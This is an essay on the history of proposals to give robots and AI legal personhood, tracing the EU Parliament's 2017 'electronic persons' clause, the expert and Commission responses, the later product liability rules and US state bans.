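Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, starting with Idaho. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, land, the weather and several other things. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

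Liability was not always the main motive for the state laws against AI personhood. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes the Idaho and Utah laws as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature as well as AI. Idaho's sponsor warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor shared Bryson's concern and wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI" (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The same article criticises the state bills for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science.

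The Idaho and Utah bans stop a robot from becoming the defendant, but they don't specify who should pay instead. They also still let people limit their liability through companies. Idaho's law expressly preserves the legal status of companies, and Liebman notes another scholar's objection that this conflicts with the ban when AI runs the company. Someone in Idaho could still transfer a delivery robot to a company that holds €50,000 and let software make all the decisions.

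## How did the idea drop out of EU policy?

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU never passed a ban like Idaho's.

Parliament had received the same advice before it voted in 2017. Its Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

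Her main argument began with a comparison to companies, which can act in law only because humans act for them. If a human also acted for the robot, she argued, making it an electronic person would add complexity and achieve nothing. If no human did, a machine with no consciousness or will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible then and probably for a long time to come.

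The second half of the argument is persuasive for the robots of 2016. The first half would also imply that companies are pointless, since they have humans behind them too, and they are hardly that. Bryson and her co-authors later worried about the opposite, that an electronic person would be too useful as a liability shield.

Nevejans also warned that legal personhood would give robots rights. She asked whether an agricultural robot could demand time off, or whether a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an old person. These were fair questions about Delvaux's draft, but lawmakers could have given robots a duty to pay damages without giving them a right to time off.

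Her practical advice was better. She thought insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would do far more for victims. She would hold the designer or producer liable for an error in the robot's algorithm, and the user or owner liable for harm done while the robot was in use or still learning. If a robot ran on open-source software, the person who programmed the harmful application would normally be liable.

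Nevejans finished the study in October 2016. By January the committee had deleted the rights but kept the electronic persons. Her study may have contributed to the deletion, but members were already proposing sceptical amendments in October.

### The open letter

Nevejans tried again in 2018, this time from outside Parliament. The Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI and robotics, and she feared it might include legal personality for robots. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign a protest letter she had written.

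The letter dates from 5 April 2018 and initially had 156 signatories, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). It had 162 when Delvaux replied on 13 April and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Gizmodo named the prominent roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila among the early signatories.

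The signatories accepted that Europe needed rules for robots. They objected to the electronic-persons clause, which they said rested on a false claim that liability for self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They blamed that claim on science fiction, a shallow understanding of machine learning, and an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots".

They then considered three models for the new status and rejected each one. The full text appears in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*:

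- If the model were a human being, a robot would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with European human rights law.
- If it were a company, there would have to be humans to represent and direct the robot, and the signatories said there were none.
- If it were a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, the arrangement would be very complicated and would not settle who was liable. It would also still need a human trustee as a last resort.

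The human-rights objection got the most attention, including the headline of Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. It is also the weakest of the three, since Parliament had removed the reference to rights more than a year earlier. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo the argument was circular because it amounted to saying that giving robots human rights would violate human rights. He agreed that current robots had no moral standing but objected to ruling it out for future ones.

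The company model matters more because, as Avila Negri finds in *Robot as Legal Person*, supporters of electronic personhood mostly had companies in mind. Giving robots human guardians, like those of rivers, would answer the signatories' objection to this model and make the status workable. But it would not make the status useful, because the law could just as easily make the guardians themselves liable.

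The signatories also overstated Parliament's position on proof, since the 2017 resolution had left room for strict liability. Their claim that people could still trace responsibility was better supported. At a seminar on the letter in Utrecht on 28 May 2018, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that the human involvement in a robot's actions could still be identified.

Another speaker, Sybe de Vries, questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status at all. The best legal basis was probably Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. But an entirely new civil law regime would be hard to introduce under that article, an obstacle the Commission would have faced with or without the letter.

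Few people were defending the proposal by then. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist not involved in the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She pointed out that cats also make autonomous decisions and nobody holds them legally responsible. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was "pleasantly surprised" that governments were considering the idea, but urged them not to rush. All the experts Gizmodo interviewed, including Hughes, thought it was too early for such a law.

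### Delvaux's reply

Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human* that Delvaux complained the experts had read only part of her report. She was surprised because she understood that some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She said Parliament had asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status, not to create one.

Mady Delvaux was right about the text. She added that she preferred a different solution, the "risk management" approach in the 2017 resolution, which would make the person best placed to prevent a risk liable for it. Her 2016 draft gave a different impression, so she may have changed her mind, but by April 2018 the politician most closely associated with electronic persons did not favour them.

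### The Commission's response

The Commission had been taking a different approach for almost a year. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling in the National Law Review, the Commission told Parliament on 16 May 2017 that it was already evaluating the 1985 product liability directive, partly to find out how far it could apply to advanced robots. It would also consider basing liability on who had created a risk or was in a position to manage it. It rejected Parliament's request for a European robotics agency and proposed an advisory body instead. The summary doesn't mention electronic persons, but it is short and could easily have left out a refusal.

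Other objections reached the Commission in 2017. In May, the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body that represents employers, unions and other groups, adopted an opinion on AI that opposed any legal status for robots. It argued that such a status would create a moral hazard, because producers might take less care if the robot became liable in their place. The secretariat of COMECE, which represents Catholic bishops in the EU, raised concerns about the clause when the Commission consulted the public on the product liability directive.

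The Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, came close to rejecting the idea on 9 March 2018, about a month before the letter. They wrote in their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) that moral responsibility "cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology". They used "moral responsibility" broadly enough to include the duty to compensate for damage. Their argument, which was about human dignity and self-awareness, doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because a company has neither and still owes damages. The statement was the advisers' own opinion and did not bind the Commission.

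In the AI strategy it published on 25 April 2018, the Commission promised guidance on how to apply the product liability directive to new technology and did not propose electronic persons. The strategy came out only twenty days after the date on the letter. Nevejans had been gathering support since March, so officials may have heard about the protest earlier, but the Commission's 2017 reply had already pointed towards changing product liability.

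### Parliament changes its mind

Two expert groups appointed by the Commission explicitly rejected legal personality in 2019. In June, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which also wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, urged policymakers not to give legal personality to AI systems or robots. The group thought this would be incompatible with human responsibility and create a serious moral hazard.

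In November a separate group on liability and new technologies examined the question in more detail and concluded that compensation did not require robots to be legal persons. Harm caused by even a fully autonomous machine, it reasoned, can generally be traced to a risk that some human or company is responsible for. Where it can't, the group thought new laws aimed at people would work better than creating a new category of legal person.

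The liability group's reasoning resembled that of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. It worried that an electronic person might have too little money to pay victims, and that courts would have to decide when to pierce an "electronic veil". The group preferred strict liability for people who operate especially risky technology, such as vehicles and drones in public spaces, and compulsory insurance in some cases.

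Parliament took the same view in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It said that legal personality was unnecessary because the harm AI systems cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked the Commission for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. It also wanted to cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Parliament had dropped option (f) but kept insurance and a form of limited liability from its earlier list.

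### Who pays now?

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's scheme either. In September 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Member states and Parliament did not agree on the directive, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

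The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is mainly about preventing harm. It puts duties on the providers that develop AI systems and on the deployers that use them, and both must be humans or organisations. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, much as Bryson had recommended. But the Act doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation.

That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after that date. It covers software, including AI systems without a physical body, which Parliament's definition of a smart robot would have excluded.

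The new directive deals with much of the difficulty that Parliament described in 2017. In the case of the care robot that broke a visitor's wrist, the visitor still has to show that the robot was defective, but a court must now consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the case is so technical that the visitor would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court can presume one once the visitor has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it.

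Other victims have to rely on national law, which differs from country to country:

| What happened | Who can be liable |
|---|---|
| A defective care robot injures a visitor | The manufacturer, under the directive |
| The same, but the manufacturer is outside the EU | The importer or the manufacturer's EU representative as well |
| The robot was safe but its owner used it carelessly | The owner, under national law |
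| A robot burns down a warehouse used only for business | Depends on national law |
| A trading program loses its clients' savings | Depends on national law |

Some gaps remain even for injuries. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter for systems whose behaviour surprises their makers. The directive also allows member states to use compensation funds for victims who get nothing because no company is liable or the liable one is insolvent. This resembles option (b) on Parliament's 2017 list, except that countries don't have to use such funds.

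### Did Bryson stop it?

In an undated note she added to her June 2016 blog post, Bryson wrote that "we did succeed in heading off the legal personality thing", partly with the 2017 article. She didn't name any official or decision that the article had influenced.

The article appeared in September 2017, seven months after Parliament's vote and four months after the Commission's reply, so it can't explain the wording of the resolution or the Commission's early interest in product liability. It could have influenced the expert groups of 2019. The liability group's worries about an underfunded electronic person closely resemble those in the article, but any lawyer familiar with companies might have the same worries.

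Bryson had more direct opportunities to make her case before the article came out. In her CV, Bryson (2025) lists a breakfast panel with Delvaux and Chatila at the European Parliament on 16 November 2016, where she gave a talk called "Artificial Intelligence versus Legal Persons". Delvaux probably heard Bryson's objections there, two months before the committee voted on the report. By then, though, Delvaux had already proposed softening parts of her draft, and the committee had Nevejans's study.

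Bryson's influence may also show in the term "moral hazard", which she used against robot personhood in June 2016, as did the Economic and Social Committee in May 2017 and the High-Level Expert Group in June 2019. The term is common in economics and insurance, so the three could have arrived at it separately. The last two are more clearly connected, because Catelijne Muller, who drafted the committee's opinion, was later a member of the expert group. Chatila, who had by then signed Nevejans's letter, was also a member. Opponents of electronic personhood therefore helped to write the official advice against it, which is better evidence for the influence of the critics as a group than for Bryson's own.
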